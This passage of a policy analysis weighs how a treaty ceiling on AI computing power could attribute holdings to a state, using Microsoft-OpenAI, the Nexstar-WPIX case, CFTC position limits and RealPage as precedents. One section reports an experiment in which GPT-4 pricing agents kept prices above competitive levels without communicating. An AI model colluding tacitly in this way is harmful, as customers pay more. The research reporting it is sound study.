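| Terms from | Computing power | Microsoft's licence |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | Microsoft is the exclusive supplier | Exclusive, with exceptions |
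| January 2025 | Microsoft has first refusal on new capacity and still supplies the API exclusively | Exclusive, with exceptions |
| October 2025 | First refusal ends; OpenAI agrees to buy another $250 billion of Azure services; the API stays on Azure | Runs to 2032 and stays exclusive until AGI |
| April 2026 | OpenAI may offer all its products on any cloud, usually on Azure first | Runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive |

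Jacobs reported in *Microsoft now owns 27% of OpenAI* that the non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, would continue to govern OpenAI with a 26% stake. An official who compared only the percentages would wrongly conclude that Microsoft, with 27%, controlled the company.

Microsoft's percentage stake in OpenAI has also fallen. Windows Central's *Microsoft watched OpenAI collect 110 billion dollars* reports that Microsoft stayed out of a large funding round in early 2026 that Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank joined. Its stake fell from 25% in June 2026 to 24% by September, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). Microsoft did not explain the fall, but issuing new shares to other investors would cause one. Under a rule with a 25% threshold, OpenAI would have stopped counting toward Microsoft that summer, even if Microsoft had sold nothing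 and their contracts had stayed the same.

By then, each company depended on the other. Infobae puts Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI at $10 billion for the quarter that ended in September 2026, almost 11% of its total sales. OpenAI had also been able to restrict Microsoft by contract. The October 2025 terms listed Microsoft's freedom to pursue AGI on its own as new, and they limited the computing power Microsoft could use if it pursued AGI with OpenAI's technology before an AGI declaration. Microsoft has since released its own family of models, and OpenAI has signed up Amazon, Oracle, Google and CoreWeave as suppliers, according to HotHardware's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*. If the CMA reexamined the partnership today, it would have less reason to find control than it had in 2025.

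### Anthropic's investors and Inflection's staff

Amazon and Google have each invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, and both supply it with computing power. The CMA looked at both partnerships in 2024 and found that neither qualified for review. It decided that Google had not acquired material influence over Anthropic. In Amazon's case, it found that Anthropic's British business was too small to meet the law's size tests, so it did not have to decide whether Amazon had material influence. The Amazon decision is therefore little help in designing an attribution rule.

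The CMA reached the opposite conclusion about Microsoft's dealings with Inflection AI, the developer of the chatbot Pi. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Inflection's core team and licensed its technology without buying the company. The CMA found that the team, its know-how and the licences together amounted to a business that Microsoft had acquired, so it could review the deal. It then cleared the deal.

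A ceiling measured in computing power would not capture most of what Microsoft gained from Inflection, and any computers that Inflection kept would still count as Inflection's. A ceiling that also measured talent would count the engineers toward Microsoft's total without an attribution rule, because they became Microsoft's own employees.

### State P's score at each level

The next table counts in full every company over which P has the stated level of control. It assumes that small shareholders own the other half of T and many of them don't vote, so S casts most of the votes at T's meetings. It also assumes that L, like OpenAI, can still make important decisions against P's wishes.

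| Test | Sum | P's aggregate share |
|---|---|---|
| Legal control | 18 + 4 | 22% |
| De facto control | 18 + 4 + 3 | 25% |
| Material influence | 18 + 4 + 3 + 5 | 30% |

S counts at every level because P owns 60% of it. T does not count under legal control, which requires more than half of the votes. L's 5% counts only under material influence, which P has through its 27% stake and the contract. Under EU law, the total would be 30% if P can veto L's budget or business plan, and 25% if it can't. If a single company owned the other half of T, it and P would probably have joint control of T under EU law, and T's 3% would count in full toward both.

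Two of these totals match those from the ownership thresholds, but they are harder to change by selling shares. Under de facto control, P could cut its stake in S to 49% and its total would stay at 25% if S's other shareholders were small and scattered, because P would still cast most of the votes. Under material influence, selling 3% of L's shares would not take L out of the total unless P also gave up its hold over L's supplies. (None of the sums includes Company N, which P runs under a service contract and which might well count under a control test.)

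One compromise is to borrow from company accounting. A company normally reports all the assets of the subsidiaries it controls. Where it has only "significant influence", it reports a proportionate share of the other company's profits and losses. Mint's *Microsoft's dealings with OpenAI still need a lot more sunlight* explains that Microsoft puts OpenAI in this second group. If a ceiling worked the same way, S and T would count in full and L would count in proportion to P's shareholding, at 1.35 points. P's total would be 26.35%, slightly over the limit. But P's influence may come mostly from the contract, so its shareholding is a poor guide to how much of L it can direct.

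### Which level suits a ceiling

Material influence seems too broad a basis for full counting. Microsoft could pressure OpenAI, but OpenAI still chose which models to build and what research to pursue, so Microsoft could not simply use OpenAI's computing power for its own projects. Several parties can also have material influence over one company. If Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank had it over OpenAI alongside Microsoft, full counting would attribute all of OpenAI's computing power to each of the four.

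A ceiling is meant to limit how much AI an actor can direct, and de facto control comes closer to that. A serious objection is that if P can cut off L's supplies, L may not dare to oppose P, even though P cannot make L's machines work for it. If the ceiling is meant to keep enough independent actors to resist any one of them, perhaps L should count toward P. The EU's idea of negative control would partly address this concern, because it covers shareholders who can block a company's strategic decisions, though not those who merely have some say in them.

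Whichever level of control a treaty uses, its officials could not copy merger law's method unchanged, because merger authorities look for a change of control at a particular time. Microsoft's material influence over OpenAI never had a full review. In 2019 the CMA did not think it worth investigating, since OpenAI was selling nothing in Britain. In February 2023 Microsoft sent the CMA a briefing note on its new agreement, and the CMA took no action because Microsoft had probably had the same influence since 2019. By the time the CMA opened its inquiry that December, it was too late to review the original investment. OpenAI had grown into a leading developer, with revenue of about $3.5 billion in 2024. Under a ceiling, L's share would have to count toward P's total for as long as P had the required control over L, and that total would rise as L grew.

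A ceiling would also require repeated assessments. The CMA took 15 months to assess the partnership once, even with legal powers to demand internal documents. In a period of about the same length, from January 2025 to April 2026, the two companies announced three new sets of terms. If a treaty body investigated each relationship as thoroughly, its findings would often be out of date by the time it published them. It could instead presume control from a few facts that are easier to establish, such as a large stake combined with exclusive supply, and let the principal try to show that the other company acts independently. Officials would also have to look at the terms over a whole year, or P and L could suspend their contract shortly before each count and restore it afterwards.

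Simple presumptions can miss some forms of influence. In January 2026 the UK government proposed a closed list of factors for finding material influence. Mondaq's *UK Government Consults On Proposals To Improve The Mergers And Markets Regimes* (2026) gives them as shareholdings or votes, board seats, special votes or vetoes, access to confidential strategic information, and commercial, financial or consultancy arrangements. The CMA supported using such a list for de facto control as well, because companies would find its decisions easier to predict. The bill now appears to be on hold, according to Travers Smith's *UK Competition Reform Not A Priority For Burnham* (2026). The list covers all three sources of influence that the CMA examined at OpenAI. Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's entire staff, which may have been its most effective move in November 2023, would be harder to fit into the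 list.

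## Nominee companies under the US television ownership cap

State P runs Company N under a contract but owns no shares in it, and the sums so far have left out N's 2%. American television has had companies like N for decades. Federal rules have long limited the share of US households that one owner's stations may reach. A broadcaster close to the limit can have a separate company hold the licence of a station that the broadcaster runs.

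In 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American broadcasters, accused Nexstar, the country's largest owner of television stations, of using a nominee company in New York to get around the ownership cap. Since then the FCC has let Nexstar exceed the cap and has voted to repeal it. Opponents are asking a court to block the repeal.

### How the FCC counts households

The limit, known as the national cap, bars a company from acquiring a station if it would then reach more than 39% of US television households. The FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026), which exempted Nexstar from the cap for one purchase, sets out the calculation. The FCC adds up all the households in every local market where the company has a station, whether or not they watch it, and divides by the national total. It counts each market only once. If a station broadcasts on UHF frequencies,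 only half of its market's households count.

Suppose a company has one UHF station in a market with 6% of the country's households, one VHF station in a market with 4%, and two UHF stations in a market with 2%. The UHF discount halves the share for markets where the company has only UHF stations, so its reach is 3 + 4 + 1 = 8%, although its markets contain 12% of households. The discount dates from analogue television, when UHF signals were harder to receive, but digital broadcasting removed most of that disadvantage. The FCC abolished the discount in 2016 and restored it the next year, so a company with only UHF stations could cover 78% of households and still comply.

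The 39% figure comes from a 2004 act of Congress, passed after the FCC had voted to raise the limit from 35% to 45%.

### Which interests count

The FCC attributes a station to anyone with a large enough interest in it, and it uses full counting.

| Interest | When the FCC attributes the station |
|---|---|
| Voting shares | At 5% of the votes, or 20% for some passive investors such as mutual funds |
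| Shares and loans combined | Above 33% of the licence holder's total assets, if the investor also supplies more than 15% of the station's weekly programming or has an interest in another station in the same market |
| Agreement to programme the station | Above 15% of weekly broadcast time, if the programmer has a station in the same market |
| Agreement to sell the station's advertising | Not at present; in some years since 2014, above 15% of weekly advertising time, if the seller has a station in the same market |

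These thresholds are much lower than the 50% and 25% used in sanctions and beneficial-ownership law, but they leave two gaps. First, an option to buy a station doesn't count until the holder exercises it. Second, the programming rule applies only in markets where the programmer already has a station, so a broadcaster with no station in New York could programme one there 24 hours a day without triggering the rule. Where the rule does apply, the market's households already count toward the programmer's national total, so it adds little or nothing to that total. The rule mostly helps enforce a separate limit on how many stations a company may own in one market.

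The FCC adopted the rule on advertising sales in 2014 because it believed that a company selling much of a station's advertising has influence over the station. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in May 2016. The court reasoned that counting more stations toward a limit makes the limit stricter, and the FCC had not finished a required review of whether the limits were still needed. The FCC completed the review and readopted the rule that August, then repealed it in November 2017 under a new chairman. The same court threw out the repeal in 2019, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision in 2021, so the repeal stands.

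The court's 2016 reasoning applies to any ceiling. A state that agrees to a 25% ceiling under a narrow attribution rule has not agreed to 25% under a broad one, so the parties to a treaty would need to negotiate the number and the rule together.

### Nexstar, Mission and WPIX

Broadcasters use the term "sidecar" for a separately owned partner that buys a station, often with a bank loan the broadcaster guarantees, and holds its licence. The broadcaster supplies programmes, staff and advertising sales under contract and keeps an option to buy the station later. The FCC's register lists the partner as the station's owner.

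Mission Broadcasting has been Nexstar's partner in many such arrangements. Nexstar owns no shares in Mission but combines Mission's accounts with its own in its annual reports, citing the loan guarantees, service agreements and purchase options. Accountants and the FCC use different tests of control, so the combined accounts don't settle whether Nexstar controls Mission's stations under FCC rules.

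NewscastStudio's *FCC rules Nexstar-WPIX deal violates ownership rules* (2024) describes how Mission came to own WPIX, a New York station. Nexstar bought the broadcaster Tribune in 2019 and had to sell some stations to stay under the cap. It sold WPIX to another broadcaster, Scripps, but kept an option to buy it back. In 2020 it passed the option to Mission, which bought the station. Nexstar then ran WPIX under a contract with Mission and held a new option to buy it.

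New York is the largest US television market, with about 6% of the country's households. WPIX broadcasts there on VHF and gets no discount, so its owner must count all of those households toward the cap. Nexstar was already close to the 39% limit and could not have owned WPIX without selling stations elsewhere.

In March 2024 the FCC issued a notice proposing fines for Nexstar and Mission. It found that Nexstar had apparently taken control of WPIX without permission. The FCC judges control by who makes the decisions about a station's programming, personnel and finances. A licence holder may hire others to do the daily work but must keep the final say. According to the notice, as quoted in Communications Daily's *Nexstar, Mission $1.8 Million NAL Creates Uncertainty for Other Broadcasters* (2024), Mission had only two part-time employees and had ceded control over personnel and other functions.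 The FCC also objected to Nexstar's role in negotiating the fees that cable and satellite companies pay to carry WPIX.

The FCC also found that Nexstar's financial interest in Mission was large enough for WPIX to count toward the cap. Lerman Senter's *FCC Issues $1.8 Million Penalty Against Nexstar and Mission; Orders Station Divestiture*, a law firm's summary, explains that Nexstar had guaranteed Mission's main bank debt and that the two companies' debts shared collateral. The FCC counted this as an interest under the rule on shares and loans. Nexstar contested the treatment of its guarantees, according to Communications Daily's *Nexstar* (2024). That treatment can greatly change the size of an interest. For example, a broadcaster that guarantees $60 million in bank loans to a company with $100 million in assets has an interest of 60% if guarantees count and zero if they don't.

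The FCC proposed fining each company $612,395 over the transfer of control, and Nexstar another $612,395 for exceeding the cap, for a total of $1,837,185. It also told Mission to sell WPIX within a year, either to an independent company or to Nexstar, if Nexstar sold enough other stations to stay under 39%.

### Nexstar's defence

Nexstar's best argument was that the FCC had approved the arrangement. The agency had reviewed the programming contract and the purchase option in 2020, and the companies had relied on its approval for more than three years. According to The Desk, Nexstar claimed that the agency was punishing it under standards that were unclear when the company acted. Mission's president called the notice "revisionist history."

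This is a fair complaint about the contract and the option, which the FCC had seen. It is weaker against findings about how the companies behaved afterwards, because officials who approve a contract can't know who will really make the decisions. According to The Desk, the FCC also said Nexstar had misled it during the Tribune purchase by promising not to help operate the stations it was selling. A treaty body that approved contracts in advance would have the same problem. It could limit this by stating which facts its approval depends on, such as who hires the staff, and withdrawing approval if those facts change.

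In a statement on the day of the notice, Nexstar (2024) also defended the general use of agreements to share services and marketing. The economic argument for them is that a newsroom, a transmitter and a sales team cost a small station almost as much as a large one, but the small station's audience brings in much less money. Two stations that share these costs may both survive where one would otherwise close or stop producing local news.

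The American Television Alliance (2024) described Mission very differently, as "not a real, independent broadcaster," and said Nexstar had fully controlled the company from the beginning. The Alliance has a financial interest in the matter because it represents cable and satellite companies, which pay more when one broadcaster negotiates for many stations.

A partnership can save money and also evade the cap, so both descriptions could be true. But the cost-sharing defence fits WPIX poorly, because the station is in New York, the market where a station can expect the largest audience. Cost sharing also doesn't explain every part of the arrangement. A loan guarantee may help a small owner borrow cheaply, but an option to buy the station doesn't reduce the cost of producing the news.

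An option to buy a station is a sign of control because it changes the owner's incentives. If the price is fixed, any rise in the station's value goes to the option holder, so the owner has little reason to invest in the station or disagree about how to run it. The owner will also struggle to sell to anyone else. US securities law goes further than the FCC and counts shares that an investor may acquire within 60 days as already owned by that investor. A ceiling could treat options on computing power the same way. Otherwise, P could keep a data centre in N's name until it needed the machines.

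### An unfinished case

The FCC said its decision was limited to the facts of the WPIX case, but the next month it raised the same concerns about another station. When Mission sought to buy WADL in Detroit, the FCC attached conditions because of Nexstar's expected role, and the sale fell through. Brendan Carr, then a commissioner and now the FCC's chairman, objected that the WPIX notice was not a final decision and that his colleagues were treating it as one.

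In its 2026 order, the FCC said that the WPIX case "remains open." Two years after the notice, the agency had neither imposed the fines nor cleared the companies. The case shows which facts the FCC considered in 2024, but it is weak evidence of what the law forbids.

### The Tegna purchase and the repeal of the cap

On March 19, 2026, Carr's FCC let Nexstar buy Tegna, a rival owner of 64 full-power stations, for $6.2 billion. The purchase raised Nexstar's reach to 54.5% with the UHF discount and 80% without it. The FCC waived the cap, reasoning that local stations needed a larger owner to bargain with the national networks and pay for local news. Opponents argued that the WPIX case raised questions about Nexstar's other partners too. The FCC replied that the waiver made this argument moot.

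Nexstar completed the purchase the same day, but it doesn't yet control how Tegna's stations operate. A group of states and the satellite company DirecTV sued on competition grounds, and a federal judge in California ordered Nexstar to keep the businesses apart. TV Tech's *Court Denies Stay of Nexstar-Tegna Merger* reports that Nexstar must let Tegna's stations operate independently until the case is resolved, and that the trial will start in July 2027. On November 17, an appeals court heard arguments over the judge's order (Jacobson, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Considers Nexstar/TEGNA Merger Appeal*). A different appeals court dismissed opponents' challenges to the FCC's approval in July (Jacobson, 2026, *D.C. Appeals Court Sides With FCC, Dismisses Nexstar-TEGNA Approval Appeal*).

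Nexstar owns all of Tegna but may not run it while the judge's order lasts. It owned none of WPIX but did run it, if the FCC's notice was right. An ownership test would therefore count Tegna toward Nexstar's total and leave out WPIX, while a test of who runs the business would do the opposite.

On August 6, 2026, the FCC voted 2–1 to repeal the cap and review large purchases case by case (CNN, *FCC repeals national TV ownership cap, a win for Trump-aligned broadcasters*, 2026). The repeal may not survive in court. In 2004 Congress told the FCC to "modify its rules" by changing 35% to 39%. The FCC reads this as an instruction about an ordinary rule, which it can later waive or change. Cable associations argue that the 39% limit is part of the statute, so only Congress can remove it (Broadband Communications Association of Pennsylvania, *Petition for Stay and Injunction Pending Judicial Review*,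 2026). Republican senator Ted Cruz has also said he doubts the FCC can act without Congress.

In late November a coalition of unions and campaign groups asked the Ninth Circuit appeals court to suspend the repeal while it considers their challenge. The request was still pending on December 1, when Butts (2026) reported it in *Coalition Asks Appeals Court to Block FCC's Repeal of TV Ownership Rule*. If the repeal stands, the cap will no longer prevent Nexstar from buying WPIX outright. A treaty could avoid this kind of dispute by stating whether the body that applies the ceiling may also waive it.

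### State P's score

N's 2% counts only under a test of who runs the business. The next table adds that test to two ownership tests, assuming that P's shares in the other companies carry votes.

| Rule | Sum | P's aggregate share |
|---|---|---|
| Full counting, 50% ownership threshold | 18 + 4 + 3 | 25% |
| The same, plus businesses P runs | 18 + 4 + 3 + 2 | 27% |
| Full counting, 5% voting threshold, plus businesses P runs | 18 + 4 + 3 + 5 + 2 | 32% |

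Adding N to the first test takes P from exactly at the ceiling to 2 points over it. To correct this, P would have to give up the final say over N's staff, money and machines, or reduce its share elsewhere. It has no shares in N to sell.

The test needs a limit, or it would cover every company that buys services from P. N could pay P for repairs, electricity and security without P deciding anything important, much as two stations can share a transmitter. For a data centre, the closest equivalent to choosing a station's programming is choosing what the machines run. If P makes that choice, N's 2% should probably count toward P even if N hires its own staff and pays its own bills.

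## Acting together: futures position limits and shared pricing software

State P neither owns nor runs State Q, so Q's 6% doesn't count toward P's total under any of the rules so far. But two independent parties can agree to use what they hold as if it all belonged to one of them. American futures law has dealt with this problem for decades, because a trader who reaches a legal limit can have a relative or a friendly firm buy more.

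### What a position limit counts

A futures contract is a promise to buy or sell a fixed amount of a commodity on a later date at a price set now. A position limit caps the number of contracts that one person may hold for speculation. Contracts that protect a business against price changes, such as a miller's wheat contracts, are generally exempt. Congress authorised the limits because it believed that excessive speculation could move prices without good reason. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates American futures markets, and its *Position Limits and the Hedge Exemption, Brief Legislative History* describes Congress's mandate as unchanged for seven decades. The CFTC's limits long applied only to farm products, but were extended to energy and metals in 2022 and 2023.

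The CFTC's attribution rule, known as rule 150.4, has four grounds for adding positions together.

| Ground | What counts toward a person's total |
|---|---|
| Ownership of 10% or more | Every position in the account or company |
| Control of trading | Every position whose trading the person controls, whatever the stake |
| Express or implied agreement | Everything the parties hold, as if they were one person |
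| Substantially identical trading strategies | The person's proportionate share of each account |

The first three use full counting. Suppose the limit is 1,000 contracts, and a firm holds 200 itself and owns 10% of a trading company that holds 900. The firm's total is 1,100, which is over the limit. Under pro rata counting, its total would be 200 + 90 = 290.

Some traders asked for pro rata counting, arguing that it would show more accurately what each of them owned. In *Aggregation of Positions* (2016), the notice that explains the current rule, the CFTC replied that stakes change whenever a company buys back or issues shares, so owners might have to recalculate their fractions every day. It added that someone with a significant stake may be able to influence all of a company's trades. The second reason is doubtful for a stake of exactly 10%, and the CFTC softened the rule by exempting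 owners whose companies trade independently.

### The Hunt family's soybeans

In 1976 and 1977, no person could hold more than three million bushels of soybean futures for speculation. The brothers Nelson Bunker Hunt and William Herbert Hunt had each reached that limit by August 1976. By April 14, 1977, the brothers, five of their children and a family company together held more than 23 million bushels, nearly eight times the limit for one person. Eight unconnected traders could have held that much, because their separate limits would have added up to 24 million.

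The CFTC sued that month. Writing for the majority of a federal appeals court in *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Nelson Bunker Hunt et al*, Judge Swygert (1979) set out the evidence that the family had acted together. Over six weeks in early 1977, two brothers each made eight trades on the same days, through the same broker, in almost the same quantities and at almost the same prices. An employee of their company prepared statements that combined their holdings, profits and losses. One brother also lent the other money for some of his purchases.

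The children's trades were easier to attribute. In late February, when both brothers were at the limit, Nelson Bunker Hunt ordered 750,000 bushels in his son's name. Six days later he ordered another 750,000, divided among accounts he had opened for his three daughters. The children didn't have enough money in their bank accounts, so he covered the cost with interest-free transfers. They had no part in opening the accounts, placing the first orders or arranging the money. William Herbert Hunt's son Douglas made his own purchases, partly with money from his father.

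The appeals court upheld the trial judge's finding that the family had broken the limit. It held that a group breaks the rule by acting in concert and together holding more than the limit, so the CFTC did not have to prove that the Hunts meant to move prices or even to exceed the limit. The majority also said the trial judge should have issued an injunction against future violations, and it told him to reconsider whether the family should give up its profits.

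Chief Judge Markey agreed that the Hunts had broken the limit but dissented on the injunction. He pointed out that the family had reported every trade on time and had submitted extensive evidence that their trading patterns differed and that no one controlled them centrally. He also noted that keeping their combined holdings under three million bushels would require someone to keep a combined record, even though such a record was one of the two grounds on which the trial judge had found them to be acting together.

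A ceiling on AI-enabled power would have the same difficulty. If P and Q count as one actor, each must know what the other holds and the two must agree on who may build next, so the rule would push them to coordinate more closely. A treaty body could reduce this effect by collecting the figures itself and telling each state only how much room it had left under the ceiling.

Before the Hunt case, the U.S. Department of Agriculture (1969) had accused a trading partnership, its managing partner and his son-in-law of following a common plan with two other family members. But the trial judge in the Hunt case called it the first clear-cut application of the limit to a family's trading.

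### Owned companies that trade separately

A parent company can own all of a subsidiary without directing its trading. Under the 2016 rule, the parent does not have to count the subsidiary's positions as its own if the two companies meet five conditions.

| Condition | How the CFTC reads it |
|---|---|
| Neither knows the other's trading decisions | Seeing end-of-day positions is not necessarily knowledge of decisions, if they don't reveal a strategy |
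| Each uses a separately developed, independent trading system | They may share software that only carries out orders, with suitable barriers |
| Written procedures keep each one's trades secret from the other | Locked doors with restricted access are generally enough, but separate desks are not |
| They share no employees who control trading decisions | They may share lawyers, accountants and board members who have no say in trades |
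| Their risk systems don't show trades or strategies to people who control the other's trading | Risk and compliance staff may see both companies' positions |

The owner has to meet the conditions, and so does the subsidiary, as far as the owner knows or should know what the subsidiary does. The owner claims the exemption by sending the CFTC a notice with a short description of the circumstances and a senior officer's statement that the conditions are met. The exemption takes effect as soon as the notice arrives, though the CFTC may later ask for proof and withdraw the exemption. An owner that honestly but wrongly believes it qualifies still has to count the subsidiary's positions.

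The CFTC had first proposed a stricter rule that would have made majority owners apply for permission and wait for a decision. It dropped the idea after companies objected that owning most of a firm doesn't always mean controlling its daily trading. Senator Carl Levin wanted the CFTC to remove the exemptions, or at least limit them to stakes of 25% and check the facts before any took effect. Otherwise, he warned, the agency would be almost unable to tell in time who really controlled a company's trades. Another critic doubted that internal barriers could withstand the pressure to make money.

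Since then the CFTC has had even less information. Ropes & Gray's *Welcome Relief* (2025) explains that CFTC staff have promised not to seek penalties against firms that meet the conditions but send a notice only when the agency or an exchange asks for one. A 2026 CFTC notice confirms that firms do not submit the reports the rule describes. Three trade associations, FIA, MFA and SIFMA AMG, argue in *No-Action Relief from Certain Position Aggregation Requirements under Commission Regulation 150.4* (2025) that the arrangement lets the agency concentrate on the relationships that matter most. This may be true, but the agency has to suspect a relationship before it can know to ask about it.

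An independence exemption suits futures better than a ceiling on computing power. The CFTC is trying to prevent price swings, so it can reasonably ask who makes the trades now. A ceiling also has to guard against what an owner could do later. If P owns 60% of Company S but doesn't direct its work, P can usually still replace S's board in a crisis and take over its machines. A treaty could offer the exemption only when the owner has also given up the power to appoint the board or handed its votes to an independent trustee for a long period.

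### Identical strategies without a large stake

The fourth ground closes a gap in the other three. Investors in commodity funds usually don't have to count the funds' positions as their own. A trader could therefore build a large bet on soybeans by buying less than 10% of each of many funds that all made the same bet, without controlling any of them. The rule makes the trader add up its share of each fund's position, however small its stake.

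Trade groups worried about the effect on ordinary investors. One commenter claimed that an investor with $10,000 in two funds of $1 billion each might have to count both funds' entire positions. The CFTC called this a misreading. If the investor had $10,000 in each fund, only $20,000 would count, converted into the equivalent number of futures contracts. Counting the full positions would have been absurd, because with no minimum stake on this ground for counting, a whole fund would be attributed to everyone with any money in it.

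The industry's harder objection was that the CFTC had given no measurable standard for when two strategies are similar enough to count as "identical." Two funds might follow the same index but buy on different days, or hold the same contracts for different reasons. In 2017 the agency's staff responded with Letter 17-37, which Mondaq's *CFTC Grants Relief on Certain Position Aggregation Requirements* summarises. They said they would recommend enforcement on this ground only against someone who used accounts with such strategies to "willfully circumvent" the limits.

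The staff extended the letter in 2019 and 2022, each time for a limited period. The latest extension, Letter 25-21 of 2025, has no fixed end date and lasts until a CFTC rule on the subject takes effect, according to FindKnowDo's *CFTC Extends No Action Relief on Certain Position Aggregation Requirements*. In practice, this ground has depended on intent for most of its life, while the ground used against the Hunts does not. A ceiling's designers should probably expect any test of similarity they leave undefined to come to depend on intent too.

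Even before the staff narrowed it, the identical-strategies ground applied only to a person who held or controlled positions in more than one account, so it did not combine the positions of two strangers who made the same trades. The campaign group Better Markets wanted the CFTC to add together the positions of all traders who follow commodity indexes. It argued that these traders buy and sell en masse under a common programme, which amounts to an implied agreement. The CFTC did not adopt this approach in its final rule.

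Another commenter asked about companies with the same owner that all buy the same trading algorithm from an outside supplier and run it with little human supervision. These companies might coordinate their trades without intending to. The CFTC answered that off-the-shelf software can count as independent as long as several parties can't use it to coordinate indirectly. This principle is sensible, but it doesn't explain how anyone would find out whether the software allows such coordination.

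### RealPage and its landlords

Competition authorities have faced a similar question about rents. RealPage sells software that recommends a rent for each apartment. In August 2024 the US Justice Department and eight states sued the company, alleging that competing landlords gave it private data about their leases and that the software used the pooled data to recommend rents to all of them. The department later added several large landlords as defendants.

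The landlords did not need to talk to each other for this to work. The department argued that their contracts with RealPage to share data and use its recommendations were themselves agreements that harmed competition. The case therefore differs from one in which several firms happen to buy the same program but share no information.

RealPage denied wrongdoing, and in November 2025 it and the department proposed a settlement with no fine and no admission of liability. Under its terms, the software may not use competitors' private data when it calculates a rent. RealPage may train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old, and the models may not estimate local effects for any area smaller than a state. RealPage must also remove or redesign features that limited rent cuts or aligned competitors' prices, and accept a court-appointed monitor.

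These terms let competing landlords keep using the same program but restrict the information that passes between them through it, much as the CFTC's conditions restrict what passes between an owner and its subsidiary.

California went further with a law, AB 325, that took effect in January 2026. It defines a common pricing algorithm as a method, used by two or more people, that relies on competitors' data to recommend or influence prices or other commercial terms. Using or distributing one is illegal if it is part of an agreement to restrain trade, or if the user or distributor coerces someone into adopting its recommendations. The law also makes it easier to bring a case, because plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action.

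Even so, the California law does not treat everyone who uses the algorithm as a single firm. The plaintiff must eventually show an agreement or coercion.

### Language models that set prices

Pricing programs may also keep prices high without any agreement or exchange of private data. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer tested this in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024). They had two copies of GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023, set prices for two competing firms in a simulated market. The copies could not send each other messages. In each round, each copy received past prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written earlier, then set a new price.

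In the basic version of this market, a unit costs 1 to make. If each firm sets its most profitable price given the other's price, both charge about 1.47. A single owner of both firms would charge about 1.92, and profits would be roughly 50% higher. Prices between these two are a sign that the firms are competing less than they could.

The researchers ran the market 21 times with each of two sets of instructions, for 300 rounds per run. Both sets told the model to maximise long-run profit, and neither mentioned collusion. The first added that the model should not do anything to undermine profitability, while the second reminded it that charging less than a competitor usually brings more sales. Prices settled above the competitive level under both sets, and higher under the first. The models' notes suggest that they kept prices high partly to avoid price wars.

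The result comes from an old model and a simple market with only two sellers, so it is weak evidence about prices in real markets with many firms. It does show that prices can look coordinated even when firms have no agreement. An investigator who looked only for messages between the firms would have found none.

Neither of the two simulated firms could tell the other what to charge, and each kept its own profits. That separation matters for an attribution rule. The case would be different if one principal had instructed both copies.

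### Inferring one actor from parallel conduct

American antitrust courts have long held that parallel conduct alone does not prove an agreement. Competitors often face the same costs and follow the same news, so they may raise prices together without agreeing to. Shared software is another reason they may do so, which makes parallel conduct even weaker evidence of an agreement.

When two firms change course on the same day, this is much weaker evidence that they are acting together if they use the same software. Suppose, using invented numbers, that investigators start with a 10% chance that two firms are acting together, and then see both change course on the same day. Firms acting together would do this 90% of the time, and unconnected firms with different software 5% of the time. If the two firms use different software, the chance that they are acting together rises to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.045)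 = 67%. But if they use the same software, and would change course on the same day 80% of the time even if unconnected, the chance rises only to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.72) = 11%.

Investigators would learn more from conduct that shared software cannot explain. The Hunt brothers' matching trades were suspicious, but two men taking advice from the same broker might have made them too. The combined statements and the loans are much harder to explain by shared advice. For computing power, similar evidence might be one laboratory giving up a profitable project so that another could use its machines, or two states dividing the stages of one training run between them.

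The supplier of the software may also be the real principal. The CFTC warns that regularly following someone else's trading suggestions is evidence that the other person controls the account. By that reasoning, a landlord who accepted almost every recommendation might be under RealPage's control. However, people also follow advice because it is good, and a landlord who remains free to ignore the software still controls the building.

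Suppose five unrelated laboratories each hold 6% of the world's computing power and use the same program to decide which jobs to run. Counted as one actor, they would hold 30%, which exceeds a 25% ceiling, even though none of them can use the others' machines. If the program's supplier can override their choices, the 30% should count toward the supplier. Otherwise, no actor has 30%, and a treaty body would have nobody it could order to cut the total.

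The best reply is that the harm may be the same whether or not the actors have agreed to act together. Tenants pay the higher rent in both cases, and Better Markets made a similar point about index traders. Five laboratories that rely on one program could also all make the same mistake at once. This is a good reason to regulate the program, as the RealPage settlement does, but a ceiling on a single actor's share is poorly suited to preventing this kind of harm.

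### State P's score

Applied to State P, rule 150.4's ownership and agreement grounds give the following totals.

| Finding | Sum | P's aggregate share |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership of 10% or more | 18 + 4 + 3 + 5 | 30% |
| The same, plus an agreement between P and Q | 18 + 4 + 3 + 5 + 6 | 36% |
| No agreement, and L proves its independence | 18 + 4 + 3 | 25% |

S, T and L all count in full because P's direct or indirect stake in each is well above 10%. Selling 3% of L's shares, which was enough under a 25% threshold, would not change this. P would have to sell more than 17% of L, or persuade officials that L decides for itself what its machines run and that P doesn't know those decisions. L's contractual dependence on P would make it difficult to persuade them. If S and T could prove their independence as well, P's total would fall to 18% even though it still owned 60% of S.

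Q's 6% counts only if officials can show an express or implied agreement about computing power. A defence treaty alone would not be enough, since allies can promise to help each other in a war and still run their computers separately. A plan to train one model on both states' machines probably would be. Following the Hunt ruling, P and Q could not defend themselves by saying they did not intend to exceed the ceiling.

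The futures rule treats the parties to an agreement as one person, so the agreement would also raise Q's total from 6% to 36%. A small state could therefore exceed the ceiling by joining a large one's project.

If P decides what Company N's machines run, the rule's control ground would add N's 2%, bringing the total to 38% with the agreement and 32% without it. The rule helps less with the 3% in R, because traders don't rent futures contracts from each other.

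## Counting allied states: the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe

Futures regulators need evidence of an agreement before they can add two traders' positions together. The negotiators of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, or CFE treaty, avoided this problem by listing the allies by name. Sixteen NATO members and six members of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's military alliance, signed it in Paris in November 1990. The treaty limited the weapons each group could hold and set a separate limit for any single state.

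### A limit for each group and a limit for each state

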